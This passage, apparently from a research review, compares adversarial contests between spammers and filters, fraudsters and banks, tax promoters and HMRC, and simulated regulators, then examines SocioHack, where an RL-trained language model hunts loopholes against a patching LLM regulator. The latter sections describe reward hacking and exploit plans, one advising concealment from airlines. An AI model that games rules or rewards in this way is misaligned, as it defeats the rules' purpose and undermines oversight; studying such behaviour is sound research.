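| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

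The tricks that disappeared were mostly easy to abandon, since a spammer can correct a date or stop using capitals in a minute. A computer named after its numerical address is often a home machine, and spammers who relied on botnets could not easily stop using home machines. *Today is my six year mark* (2010), by a Microsoft spam fighter, names the growth of botnets as the biggest change since 2004. The other big change was the shift to sending spam through reputable services such as Gmail and Yahoo. Some tricks may also have survived because a single rule seldom adds enough points to block a message.

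Each release did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers noticed the new rules and changed tactics. That is probably part of the explanation, but the developers also wrote rules for tricks that were unusually common at the time, and many of these would have become rarer anyway.

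In 2003, spammers widely used formatting code to break up suspicious words. Calais Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline of this trick to filters, but the decline began at the end of 2003, and SpamAssassin had no rule against the trick until 2004. Other filters may have caught it earlier.

There is less evidence that old tricks return. The share of spam that the 2007 release detected best rose again in 2010, after the 2009 release had dropped 253 older rules. Spammers may have noticed and gone back to tactics the new version no longer caught. Others may never have stopped, because they were still using old mailing software. Even in 2010, about 40% of spam matched an older release better than the newest one. A filter that drops old rules to make room for new ones can therefore let in spam it used to block.

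Wang, Irani and Pu's later study, *Is Email Business Dying?*, followed the same archive over the fifteen years to 2013 and concluded that spam had become more changeable but was not dying out.

### From forged cards to persuaded victims

Payment fraud has a more useful outcome measure than spam, because banks record how much money criminals take. The figures below come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. UK Finance is campaigning for technology companies to pay part of the cost of fraud, so its explanations need more caution than its totals.

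A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies the stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copied data is useless in a shop that requires the chip. UK Finance says losses on counterfeit cards have fallen since 2008, first because of British chip cards and then because other countries adopted chips. Criminals kept using copied stripes in countries without chip readers.

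The chip gave no protection when someone typed a card number into a website. By 2016, fraudulent purchases by internet, phone or post made up 70% of card fraud. Banks then added checks such as one-time passcodes sent to the customer's phone, and criminals learned to trick customers into reading out the codes.

In another kind of fraud, the *authorised push payment* scam, the criminal tricks the victim into sending the money, for example to a fake investment firm. The criminal doesn't need the victim's card or password, and identity checks can't stop the payment because the real customer is making it.

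| Losses, £ million | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 96.3 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 104.0 | 109.8 |
| Remote purchases | 432.3 | 506.4 | 452.6 | 412.5 | 360.5 | 423.5 |
| Authorised scams | – | – | 420.7 | 583.2 | 459.7 | 576.4 |

Comparable figures for authorised scams begin in 2020. Losses from these scams rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from fraud that the victim had not authorised fell 2% to £343.5 million, so losses from the two kinds are now almost equal.

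The mix of authorised scams has also changed. Scams in which the criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, perhaps by posing as the victim's solicitor and sending new account details, made up more than half of authorised losses in 2020 and just under a quarter, £139 million, in 2025. Banks can now check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, which helps to expose diverted payments. The check does little when the victim intends to pay the criminal, as in investment, romance and purchase scams. Losses to scams of this kind rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

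This looks like displacement, since losses grew where the new checks were weakest. But the fall in diverted payments since 2020 is much smaller than the rise in the other scams, and would probably account for less than half of it even if every pound had moved across. The rest must have other causes, such as new criminals, better opportunities online or more reporting by victims. The card figures can't be used to trace individual criminals either, and they begin too late to show the original move from shops to remote purchases.

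### Late reports and missing outcomes

UK Finance records a scam when someone confirms it, which can be years after the payment. A victim may believe in an investment or a romance for a long time, so some losses in the 2025 figures began well before 2025. Once victims report a scam, firms act quickly, closing 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Most long delays therefore come before the victim reports the scam.

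Late reports can make fraud seem to be falling when it isn't. Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds every month, and victims report 50 in the same month, 30 in the next and 20 in the month after. At the end of June, the records show 100 frauds for April, 80 for May and 50 for June. A filter trained on June's payments would treat the 50 unreported frauds as genuine payments. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a competition that tested spam filters with both immediate and delayed feedback. Testing under both conditions is a sensible precaution for any system that learns from reports.

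A bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. UK Finance says banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted, but nobody can observe what would have happened to that money. Facebook dealt with this problem by not blocking a small *holdout group* of flagged actions. If the software labels friend requests as unwanted, for instance, engineers can let a few through and count how many the recipients reject.

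Suppose a bank flags 10,000 payments, lets a random 100 of them through, and finds that 30 are fraudulent. About 70% of the payments it blocked were probably genuine, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. Because this test lets 30 frauds through, the bank may prefer to hold the sampled payments and investigate them thoroughly instead.

Better detection can also hide a growing threat. UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money. If criminals make 1,000 attempts and banks stop 60%, UK Finance records 400 cases. If attempts double and banks stop 80%, it still records 400.

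Whether fraud appears to be rising also depends on who is counting. Business Quarter reports that cases of unauthorised fraud fell by 17% in the first half of 2026, to 1.64 million. For the same months, Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports more than 220,000 filings to the National Fraud Database, a record for the first half of a year. Both trends can be correct because the sources count different things. UK Finance counts each card or account that lost money, so one person with two defrauded cards is two cases. The database counts filings, which increased because of a surge in account takeovers and identity fraud.

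### Testing the Red Queen description

The wording of spam is a fairly good fit for the Red Queen pattern, in which both sides keep changing and neither gains a lasting lead. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, a report by undergraduates at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that the filter was about as effective at the end of two years as at the start, although both it and the spam had changed.

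Total British fraud losses stayed between £1.17 billion and £1.31 billion every year from 2020 to 2025, while the methods of fraud changed. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation or the growth in payments. Card fraud took 8.4p of every £100 spent in 2016 and 5.7p in 2025, so the banks made progress against card fraud even though the annual loss hardly changed.

Criminals needed more than twice as many cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025 as in 2016 to steal slightly less money. The average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, and UK Finance credits passcodes and similar checks with lowering it. The result for the public is mixed, because criminals defrauded 3.2 million cards this way in 2025, up from 1.4 million in 2016.

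Counterfeit card fraud is an exception to the Red Queen description. Losses from it fell by 87% between 2016 and 2025 and have stayed near £5 million since 2021. Chips stopped most of this fraud because a criminal who copies a card's magnetic stripe can't produce the codes that the chip generates, whereas a spammer can get around a new rule by changing a few words. Total card losses, however, were only 4% lower in 2025 than in 2016.

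## Amending tax rules: how loopholes are closed and reopened

A tax adviser can often rearrange a transaction until it no longer fits the wording of a rule. The economist Edward Kane calls the resulting cycle of avoidance and re-regulation the *regulatory dialectic*. In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, Kane (2012) describes it in terms borrowed from Hegel. A new rule is the thesis, avoidance is the antithesis, and the revised rule is a synthesis that becomes the next thesis. Avoidance here means using a loophole, whereas evasion means breaking the rule. Kane expects the cycle never to settle, because avoidance comes quickly and re-regulation usually takes a long time.

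Kane writes about banking. American deposit insurance covers each customer of a bank up to a fixed limit. A network called CDARS lets one customer insure as much as $50 million by splitting the deposit among many member banks, so that each piece stays below the limit. More than 3,000 institutions had joined by 2012, and Kane argues that authorities hesitate to ban a practice once it is that common. An earlier paper, *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (Kane, 1981), proposed that bank managers adapt better than their regulators, and that rapid change in technology and markets widens the gap.

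This describes a contest and is not a tested law, and it doesn't explain why some amendments last for decades and others for months. Tax records are a better source for that.

### What decides whether an amendment holds

Britain has unusually good records of tax avoidance schemes because it has required advisers to report them since 2004. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, defines tax avoidance as using tax law to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. Under the disclosure regime, known as DOTAS, a *promoter* (a person or firm that designs and sells avoidance schemes) must describe a scheme to HMRC if it matches one of several official *hallmarks*. The promoter must do so within five days of first marketing the scheme, according to the guidance in *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*. HMRC then issues a reference number, which each customer must put on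 their tax return.

Before 2004, HMRC found most schemes by reading tax returns, which arrived months after the end of the tax year. Disclosure by the promoter can be far quicker. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012) describes a scheme that created artificial property losses for wealthy people to set against their other income. The promoter disclosed it on 5 March 2012, and ministers announced a change in the law on 13 March. A promoter that signs up 50 customers a month would have 750 after a delay of 15 months, but only about 20 if disclosure took five days and the announcement another eight.

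Parliament backdated that law to the day of the announcement, so nobody could rush into the scheme while the bill was going through. The law did not reach further back, so HMRC had to challenge earlier users under the old law. Such challenges are slow. A promoter disclosed one scheme involving employee trusts in July 2007, and HMRC expected the case to reach a tribunal in 2013. Users keep the disputed money in the meantime, although they owe interest if they lose. Backdating a law further would take away more of the profit, but it would also catch people who had relied on the law as it stood.

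A quick amendment may still be too narrow. HMRC counted 82 variants of the *partnership loss scheme*, in which investors claim losses larger than the sums they put in. The first amendments targeted a version that used tax relief for films, and later ones restricted relief for anyone who took no active part in the business. After one such change in March 2007, promoters began selling schemes based on interest payments instead, and by 2012 those schemes had put an estimated £1.1 billion of tax at risk. The Ecuadorian firms that raised their reported costs adapted in much the same way.

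Broad rules against avoidance burden honest taxpayers more than narrow ones do. Many recent avoidance schemes pay workers a small taxed wage and the rest as an untaxed "loan". A hallmark covering every untaxed payment to an employee would catch these schemes, but also an employer's refund of a train fare. HMRC therefore asked in *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) whether a new hallmark should exclude reimbursed expenses.

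Speed, breadth and backdating all affect one calculation. Suppose a promoter earns fees of *r* a month, the authority needs *T* months to stop each version of a scheme, and a new version costs *K*. Redesign pays whenever

*rT* > *K*

Faster detection lowers *T*. A broader patch raises *K*, because small changes no longer work. Backdating lowers *r*, since customers will pay less for a tax saving that Parliament may cancel.

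Since 2021, HMRC has been able to issue a *stop notice*, which orders a promoter to stop selling a particular scheme. Promoters often close the company that received the notice and sell a similar scheme through another one, a practice known as phoenixing. In an illustration from HMRC, the second company earns about £1 million a month in fees and trades for four months before it receives its own notice. The promoter can therefore earn up to £4 million from the new version, and registering a company costs almost nothing by comparison. Cutting the delay to one month would still leave £1 million. HMRC proposed a universal notice that would forbid anyone to sell the same or a similar scheme, so promoters would gain nothing by changing companies.

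### Twenty years of official figures

Promoters disclosed 2,289 schemes in the eight years to spring 2012. The annual number fell from more than 500 in the first two years to between 118 and 177 from 2008–09 onwards. Over the same period, Parliament made 93 changes to tax law to reduce avoidance.

The National Audit Office nevertheless found no evidence that people were using schemes less. Between 2005 and 2011, the number of tax returns reporting a partnership loss scheme rose from 337 to 2,169, and the number reporting an employee trust scheme rose from 73 to 1,606. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, because up to 40% of users left out the reference number in 2007 and HMRC tightened the rules the following year. People must also report a scheme every year it saves them tax, so the same person can appear several times.

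Promoters who ignored the duty to disclose faced little risk of a serious penalty. HMRC opened 365 enquiries into possible non-disclosure between 2007 and 2012, and obtained 11 penalties of £5,000 each over the life of the regime. A promoter could usually produce a lawyer's opinion that the scheme didn't need disclosing, and this counted as a reasonable excuse.

HMRC reported in 2025 that disclosures of tax avoidance schemes had declined over time, which could mean fewer schemes or more concealment. Disclosure has worse consequences than it did in 2004, because HMRC can now make users of a disclosed scheme pay the disputed tax up front. This gives promoters more reason to argue that their schemes fall outside the hallmarks that trigger disclosure. HMRC says promoters do argue this, and that they also redesign schemes to avoid disclosure.

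Estimates of lost tax are a better guide. HMRC puts the annual loss from schemes marketed to individuals at about £0.5 billion, down from £1.5 billion in 2005–06. HMRC's *Illustrative tax gap by behaviour* gives about £0.2 billion for marketed schemes in 2023–24, though the two figures may not cover the same thing. Large accountancy firms have mostly left the market, and HMRC knows of 20 to 30 organisations that still sell schemes to the public.

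Kane was right that the contest would continue, but the regulator's position seems to have improved a good deal. It is hard to say how much of this is due to disclosure, because HMRC acquired many other powers over these years and public attitudes to avoidance may have changed as well. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026) reports that on 18 March 2026 HMRC also gained the power to fine people for non-disclosure without going to a tribunal first.

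### Narrow rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, which settle in advance what counts as a violation, from *standards*, which leave more of that judgement until after someone has acted. "Drive no faster than 70" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. In 1992 the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules suit behaviour that comes up often, because a rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work each time someone has to interpret it.

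Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per case to apply. The rule is cheaper overall after 30 cases. Now suppose promoters redesign their scheme after every 20 cases, and each redesign requires a new rule. Every batch of 20 then costs 120 under rules and 80 under the standard, so rules never become the cheaper option. Adaptive opponents therefore make standards more attractive, even when the behaviour is common.

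A standard can also catch a scheme that nobody foresaw, but it leaves firms unsure what is allowed. Suppose a firm would gain 10 from a genuine reorganisation but sees a 20% chance that the authority will call it abusive, at a cost of 60. The expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the firm abandons a harmless plan that a clear rule would have allowed.

Britain tried to limit this drawback when it adopted a general rule against tax abuse, which is really a standard. In 2011, an independent review led by the barrister Graham Aaronson advised against a broad rule and recommended a narrow one aimed at abusive schemes. The rule Parliament passed in 2013 applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. Such a strict test is unlikely to catch honest taxpayers, but moderately artificial schemes can also escape it.

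Some critics reply that standards don't stay broad, because courts narrow them case by case. Promoters can then copy the designs that courts uphold and change the features that led courts to reject others. The National Audit Office found that promoters did both.

British case law has shifted back and forth, though. In 1936 the courts held that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and they read tax statutes literally. In 1981 they allowed judges to consider a series of transactions as a whole, which made avoidance harder. A 2004 decision tied that approach to the purpose of the particular statute, which allowed some schemes that judges disliked to succeed. In 2011 an appeal judge reluctantly found for taxpayers who had gained "benefits that Parliament cannot possibly have intended".

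The newest British measures combine a standard with specific rules. HMRC's *Tackling promoters of marketed tax avoidance* describes a ban on promoting any scheme with no realistic prospect of success, which is the standard. It also describes a power to list further arrangements that nobody may promote, so officials can add rules without waiting for a new Act.

### STEALTH: audits that evolve

Researchers have also tried to predict tax schemes before anyone sells them. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes STEALTH, a program that evolves tax schemes and audit plans against each other. The researchers tested it on iBOB, a known American scheme.

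In iBOB, Mr Jones owns nearly all of a hotel through a chain of partnerships. His share of the sale price would be $198. His *basis*, the cost he may subtract before paying tax, is $119, so he would owe tax on $79. Before the sale, a family trust he controls buys the partnership stake from another of his partnerships with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to pay. A provision of partnership tax law then lets the trust raise the basis to $198, so the taxable gain is zero when the hotel is sold.

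STEALTH stores each scheme as a list of whole numbers. A grammar, a set of rules for building valid sentences, turns the numbers into transactions. At each choice, the program divides the next number by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one. There are five possible parties, numbered 0 to 4, so 11 leaves a remainder of 1 and selects party 1, a partnership called NewCo. Random changes to the numbers therefore produce new transactions instead of nonsense. The simulation rejects any that are impossible, such as selling an asset the seller doesn't own.

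An audit plan is a set of weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, one for each kind of suspicious event. If event *i* occurs *f*ᵢ times in a scheme, the scheme's audit score is

*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

which stands for the likelihood of an audit. A scheme that produces a deductible loss of *d* earns *d*(1 − *s*), and the audit plan earns the negative of this. With *d* = 79, a scheme earns 47.4 if its audit score is 0.4 and 7.9 if the score is 0.9.

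Each run had 100 schemes and 100 audit plans. The program tested every member of one population against half of the other, copied the more successful ones, recombined them and made random changes. It repeated this for 100 generations. Hemberg and colleagues did 100 runs of each of three experiments:

| What the audit plan could detect | Result |
|---|---|
| Three suspicious patterns, but not iBOB | Schemes and audits sometimes cycled at first. iBOB emerged in 34% of runs and then took over |
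| All four, including iBOB | Audits caught every profitable scheme, and the weights stayed constant |
| All four, but the lowest weight always became zero | Schemes and audits kept cycling |

The zero weight in the third experiment represents an authority with too few staff to check everything. A scheme that uses the unchecked pattern spreads quickly, the audit plans slowly shift weight to that pattern, and another pattern goes unchecked.

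The researchers designed the third experiment to produce cycles, so it is poor evidence that real tax enforcement goes through them. Comparing the three experiments is more informative. The best scheme settled in the blind spot when it was permanent, and avoidance stopped paying when there was none. Cycles lasted only when closing one gap opened another.

STEALTH also worked on a longer chain of partnerships. It found the version of iBOB that still saved tax and never produced a similar-looking one that saved nothing. But it could only recombine the parties, assets and grammar that the researchers had supplied, and they had not compared its schemes with real tax returns.

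### The AI Economist: rates that learn

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) gave a simulated government control of tax rates. In the larger of the paper's two kinds of economy, workers with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. The government is a program called the planner, which sets one tax rate for each of a fixed set of income brackets. The same rates apply to everyone, and the planner has no access to workers' skill levels.

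The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning. On the inner level, each worker learns to do as well as possible after tax. On the outer level, the planner learns tax rates that improve a chosen measure of social welfare. Training tends to be unstable because each side keeps changing while the other learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a two-phase solution in which the workers first adapt to random taxes, and then the planner joins and both sides learn together. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), also used *entropy regularisation*, a bonus for varied choices that discourages either side from settling on a habit too soon.

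In a simple one-step economy, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the theoretically best tax schedule, and the planner's schedule matched it to within statistical noise. In the larger economy, the 2020 version improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the Saez formula.

The planner achieved this although the workers had learned to avoid tax. Some of them alternated between high and low incomes. This can lower their total tax when middle incomes face the highest rates, as they did under the learned schedule. With hypothetical rates of 10% on the first 50 of income, 60% on the next 50 and 20% on anything above 100, a worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 35 a year, or 70 in total. A worker who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 5 + 30 + 20 = 55. The simulation taxed each period separately, so the workers could find this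 strategy without anyone programming it.

The 16% gain therefore accounts for avoidance, but only the kinds that the simulation allowed. Workers could change how much they earned and when, but could not hide income or move abroad. According to the survey, the ranking of tax schedules also depends on which welfare measure the researchers choose.

Later work, such as the tax experiment by Karten and colleagues, replaced the trained networks with language models that adapt in context. Language-model workers start with whatever the model has learned about taxes and jobs, while workers in the AI Economist had to learn everything by trial and error. The planner still controlled only the tax rates.

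### Law in Silico: text written from disputes

A language model can also write the law. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated an isolated town with one company and three workers. The company tries to maximise profit and can cut wages, demand overtime or spend less on safety. The workers can negotiate, strike, damage property or sue. Everyone acts twice a month for four months.

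The town starts with no laws. When a worker sues, a model acting as judge decides whether the company broke an existing law, and may not impose a penalty if no law covers the case. At set intervals, another part of the system, acting as legislature, reads the lawsuits, especially those that no law covered, and decides whether to add, change or repeal a law. The legislature therefore learns where the gaps are from workers' complaints, as HMRC does from promoters' disclosures.

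In the simulations, the company ignored the first lawsuits because no law applied. The legislature began closing loopholes in the second month, and the company switched to practices that were still unregulated. The workers' welfare, a weighted score of cash, wages, hours and safety spending, eventually averaged 67.5, compared with 58.8 in a town that never had laws. The standard deviations were 7.2 and 11.8, across six runs of each simulation. If they describe the spread between runs, chance could plausibly explain the difference.

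Wang and colleagues also gave some towns a corrupt legal system, in which any ruling or law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed. Workers there filed about half as many lawsuits, 3.7 per run instead of 7. A legislature that learns about loopholes from lawsuits would hear less about them while the company was exploiting them more.

The welfare figures compare a town with no laws to one whose laws keep changing. Measuring how much the changes themselves contributed would require a third town whose laws stopped changing after the first round of legislation.

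The regulated party is an important part of the design. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), language models also propose laws and vote on them, but no agent is subject to those laws or gains by evading them. The experiment therefore provides evidence about persuasion and alliances, but can't show whether a law would withstand attempts to evade it.

### What each simulated regulator can change

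| Simulation | What the regulator changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STEALTH | How much weight auditors give each suspicious pattern | Tax law and the list of patterns |
| AI Economist | The tax rate in each bracket | The brackets, the tax period and what counts as income |
| Law in Silico | The text of the law | The way disputes reach the legislature |

An auditor like STEALTH's could give weight to large swings in income if its designers had listed that pattern, but the workers who alternated their income broke no law, so an audit would find nothing to correct. The AI Economist's planner could bring the middle and top rates closer together, which would make the trick less profitable but would also change the tax that everyone else pays. A regulator that writes text could tax people on their average income over two years. In the example above, the alternating worker would then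 owe 70, the same as the steady worker, whose bill would not change.

Results are harder to check when laws are written as free text, because someone has to interpret each new law. The first two simulations avoid this by calculating every tax bill by formula. In Law in Silico, the same language model plays the company, the workers, the judge and the legislature. If the model overlooks a loophole when it drafts a law, it may also overlook it when it plays the company, and the law would then seem to have fewer loopholes than it does. The regulator in Liu and colleagues' experiments also patches text, so testers should check which models write the patches and which look for ways around them.

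## Language models against a regulator that patches loopholes

In Law in Silico, the same language model wrote the laws and looked for ways around them. Liu and colleagues gave these jobs to different models in their benchmark, SocioHack. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, proposes plans for doing well under a set of rules. Google's Gemini-3-flash acts as the regulator and writes a patch when a plan exploits a loophole. Reinforcement learning updates Qwen's parameters after every round, while Gemini's stay fixed, so the regulator adapts only through its growing list of patches.

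### The rules and what the model sees

SocioHack contains 72 environments, each with a role, a task, a set of plain-language rules and a scoring scheme. In the 32 *historical* environments, the rules come from real institutions that later closed a loophole. They include a US securities rule on share sales by company insiders, airline ticket contracts and the salary cap in professional basketball. Liu and colleagues removed the later amendments and kept them as an answer key. A model rediscovers a known loophole when it proposes a plan that exploits a gap that one of these amendments closed.

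For the 20 *synthetic* environments, GPT-5.1 wrote new rules around planted loopholes. One type of loophole is a per-applicant limit that someone can get around by opening several accounts. People then checked that each loophole was possible to find but not obvious. GPT-5.1 also moved these environments into invented worlds to make 20 *fictional* ones, with the same scoring and mechanics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, mentions one where a hospital became a "restoration sanctum".

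Qwen receives the rules, the scoring scheme and the patches so far. Its instructions are to score well and don't mention looking for loopholes. It has no access to the answer key, the list of actions that count in the simulation, or the rules that determine their outcomes.

### One round

Qwen writes six plans in each round. In an invented environment, a city might give a clinic 10 points for every patient it discharges within a week. One of the six plans is to discharge patients early and readmit them as new cases.

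Gemini first checks whether the plan breaks any existing patch. If it does, the reward is zero. Otherwise, Gemini works out which of the listed actions the plan involves, estimates their results from the hidden rules, and adds up the points. Suppose the clinic plan scores 420 and the best score in earlier rounds was 300. The reward is

*R* = *η* + *q*

where *η* is 1 if the plan beats the earlier best and 0.5 if it obeys the patches but doesn't beat it. The plan's rank among the round's acceptable plans gives *q*, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The clinic plan has the highest score, so its reward is 1 + 1 = 2.

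Training then compares this reward with the group's average. Suppose three other acceptable plans score 310, 250 and 100, and the last two plans break a patch. With evenly spaced ranks, the six rewards are 2, 1.67, 0.83, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 0.83. The clinic plan's reward is 1.17 above the average, so training makes plans like it more likely. The rewards of the two plans that break a patch are 0.83 below the average, so training makes plans like them less likely.

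Finally, Gemini writes a patch, such as "a patient readmitted within 30 days does not count as discharged", and adds it to the prompt for the next round. A standard run has ten rounds, or 60 plans per environment.

Because the formula uses ranks, a plan that scored 42,000 would earn the same reward as the one that scored 420. A plan that used no loophole would also earn that reward if it scored 420, because the formula doesn't measure whether a plan defeats the purpose of the rules. Liu and colleagues identify loopholes afterwards by comparing the plans with the answer key.

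### What training added

*Recall* is the share of amendments in the answer key that at least one plan matches. *Precision* is the share of distinct plans that match an amendment. Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that use the same number of plans but do not change Qwen's parameters. One-pass sampling draws all the plans at once, without patches. Prompting with patches shows Qwen the growing list of patches in every round. Evolutionary search uses a language model to combine and alter high-scoring plans.

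| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the historical rules, the model trained with reinforcement learning had the highest recall and precision. The figures are consistent with an answer key of ten amendments per environment, or 320 in total. If so, the trained model found 196 amendments, one-pass sampling found 172, and prompting with patches found 137.

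The airline environment suggests why a model did worse when it could read the patches than when it couldn't. When Qwen only read the patches, it responded to each one with a narrower version of *hidden-city ticketing*, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket that connects at the real destination and skips the last flight. One plan from the trained model matched nine of the ten amendments. It combined hidden-city ticketing with comparing fuel surcharges between airlines, and advised travellers to keep their frequent-flyer accounts off these bookings. That advice looks more like concealment than compliance, so not everything that SocioHack counts as a loophole is a lawful way around a rule.

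The trained model did not lead on the other two sets. Liu and colleagues point out that each of these environments concentrates its weakness in a planted loophole, so there is little left to find after the first success. That would explain a tie, but not why one-pass sampling beat training by 8.5 points on the fictional set, a larger gap than training's 7.5-point lead on the historical one.

Training also seems to have produced few new exploits. Only about 13% of the trained model's historical plans used a mechanism that was missing from the one-pass samples. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies models trained against language-model judges, explains that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model already produces it and the judge rewards it. On this account, training makes a model propose its rare exploits more often. It reinforces an exploit especially strongly when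 most other plans fail. If the other five plans in the clinic example had all broken a patch, a reward of 2 would have been 1.67 above the average instead of 1.17.

Even the lead on historical rules may come partly from chance or from how each method's plans were recorded. Training had little time to change anything before the first plan was recorded in each run, yet those first plans already matched 44% of the amendments on average, compared with 34% for one-pass sampling. The main results are also single figures, with no spread across repeated runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluations, lists the number of independent runs among the details a report on reward hacking should state.

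The same survey cites evidence from another benchmark that reinforcement learning can make exploits more common. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the benchmark's tasks 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning. The survey calls this evidence suggestive because the comparison covers only one family of models.

SocioHack also provides some evidence of general learning. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen on the historical rules alone and tested saved versions on the other two sets. The best version beat the models trained directly on those sets by more than 15 points, which also puts it ahead of one-pass sampling on both. Picking the best version after seeing the scores inflates the gain, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

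### The comparison with frozen rules

None of the methods trained the model against rules that stayed the same. Arranging the historical results by whether the model was trained and whether the regulator patched shows the gap:

| | No patches | Growing list of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters fixed | 53.75% | 42.81% |
| Parameters trained | Not tested | 61.25% |

The right-hand column supports the claim that training helps against a regulator that patches loopholes. The top row suggests that patches alone reduce recall. The missing figure is needed to determine how patching affects a model in training.

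Liu and colleagues argue that parameter updates turn patches into a signal to explore, so the model moves on to loopholes it would otherwise have ignored. This is plausible, because a model trained on frozen rules might settle on the most profitable exploit and repeat it. Recall counts distinct loopholes, so it would then be low. But frozen rules would also let the model keep trying variations without running into patches, and it might find 61% of the loopholes or more. Training on a frozen copy of each environment, with the same 60 plans, would be an easy way to settle the question.

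### Does patching ever settle?

Liu and colleagues also ran five historical environments for 100 rounds instead of ten, or about 600 plans each:

| Environment | Different loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score, counting from 0 | Final pass rate | Known loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
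| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

They conclude that patching doesn't lead to stability, because new patches keep redirecting the search towards subtler loopholes. In support, they report that the total number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 rounds, long after most scores had peaked. In the airline environment, the best score came in round 0, before training had changed the model.

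In four of the five environments, no plan passed in the last round. The accumulated patches may have become so restrictive that almost no plan was acceptable. Qwen may also have broken some constraints by mistake because its prompt contained dozens of them.

Liu and colleagues observe that low-scoring plans from late in the runs often kept the old exploit but described it in more compliant-sounding language. This shows that the model was still producing plans that relied on the same loophole. If the patch check rejected those plans, though, the patches were working.

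The reward formula could also stall a training run. If all six plans break a patch, they all receive zero reward, so none scores above or below the average and the model learns nothing from that round. It can then recover only if it happens to write an acceptable plan, unlike in an arms race where both sides keep improving.

One round is too few to choose between these explanations. With six plans, a pass rate of 17% means one plan passed. Even if each plan had a one-in-six chance of passing, all six would fail about a third of the time. The pass rate over the last 20 rounds would be more informative, as would checking a set of ordinary, honest plans against the final list. If those plans also fail, the patches are too broad. Gemini rated individual patches for whether they restricted legitimate behaviour, but 58 patches together can block legitimate behaviour that no single patch would.

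The basketball run is also a reason to avoid a general claim. The model found only 12 loopholes there in about 600 plans, compared with 64 in the drug-patent run, so how long the contest lasts may depend on the rules.

### Patching the wording or the mechanism

A patch can forbid the move the regulator saw but leave in place whatever made it profitable. Liu and colleagues say many of Gemini's patches did this, and their main example is the drug-patent environment.

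The environment is based on the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which governs how generic copies of a drug reach the American market. When a brand-name company sues a generic rival for patent infringement, the Act can delay approval of the generic for up to 30 months. Some companies obtained several delays in a row by listing more patents, until 2003, when Congress largely limited them to one. Companies could also pay a rival to settle the lawsuit and stay off the market for a while. In 2013 the Supreme Court decided in *FTC v. Actavis* that these payments can violate competition law. In another tactic, *product hopping*, companies move patients to a slightly different version of the drug before the generic arrives. Liu and colleagues report that bills to restrict this tactic had still not passed in 2026.

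All these tactics make money by adding months without competition. Suppose a company gets 90 months from three delays of 30. If a patch allows only one delay, the company can add a settlement worth 36 months and a new formulation worth 24, which brings it back to 90. A patch to the mechanism would cap the total delay from all sources at, say, 30 months, so the company could no longer make up the loss by switching tactics. The drawback is that the cap would also apply to a company with a strong patent and a real improvement to its drug.

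In SocioHack's drug-patent run, the first patch limited the 30-month delays. The next ones dealt with settlements and payments to rivals. Later patches restricted product hopping, limited the number of lawsuits per drug, and capped the total exclusivity a company could gain from reformulations. Liu and colleagues note that the patches follow the order of the real reforms, then continue into reforms that Congress has debated but not enacted.

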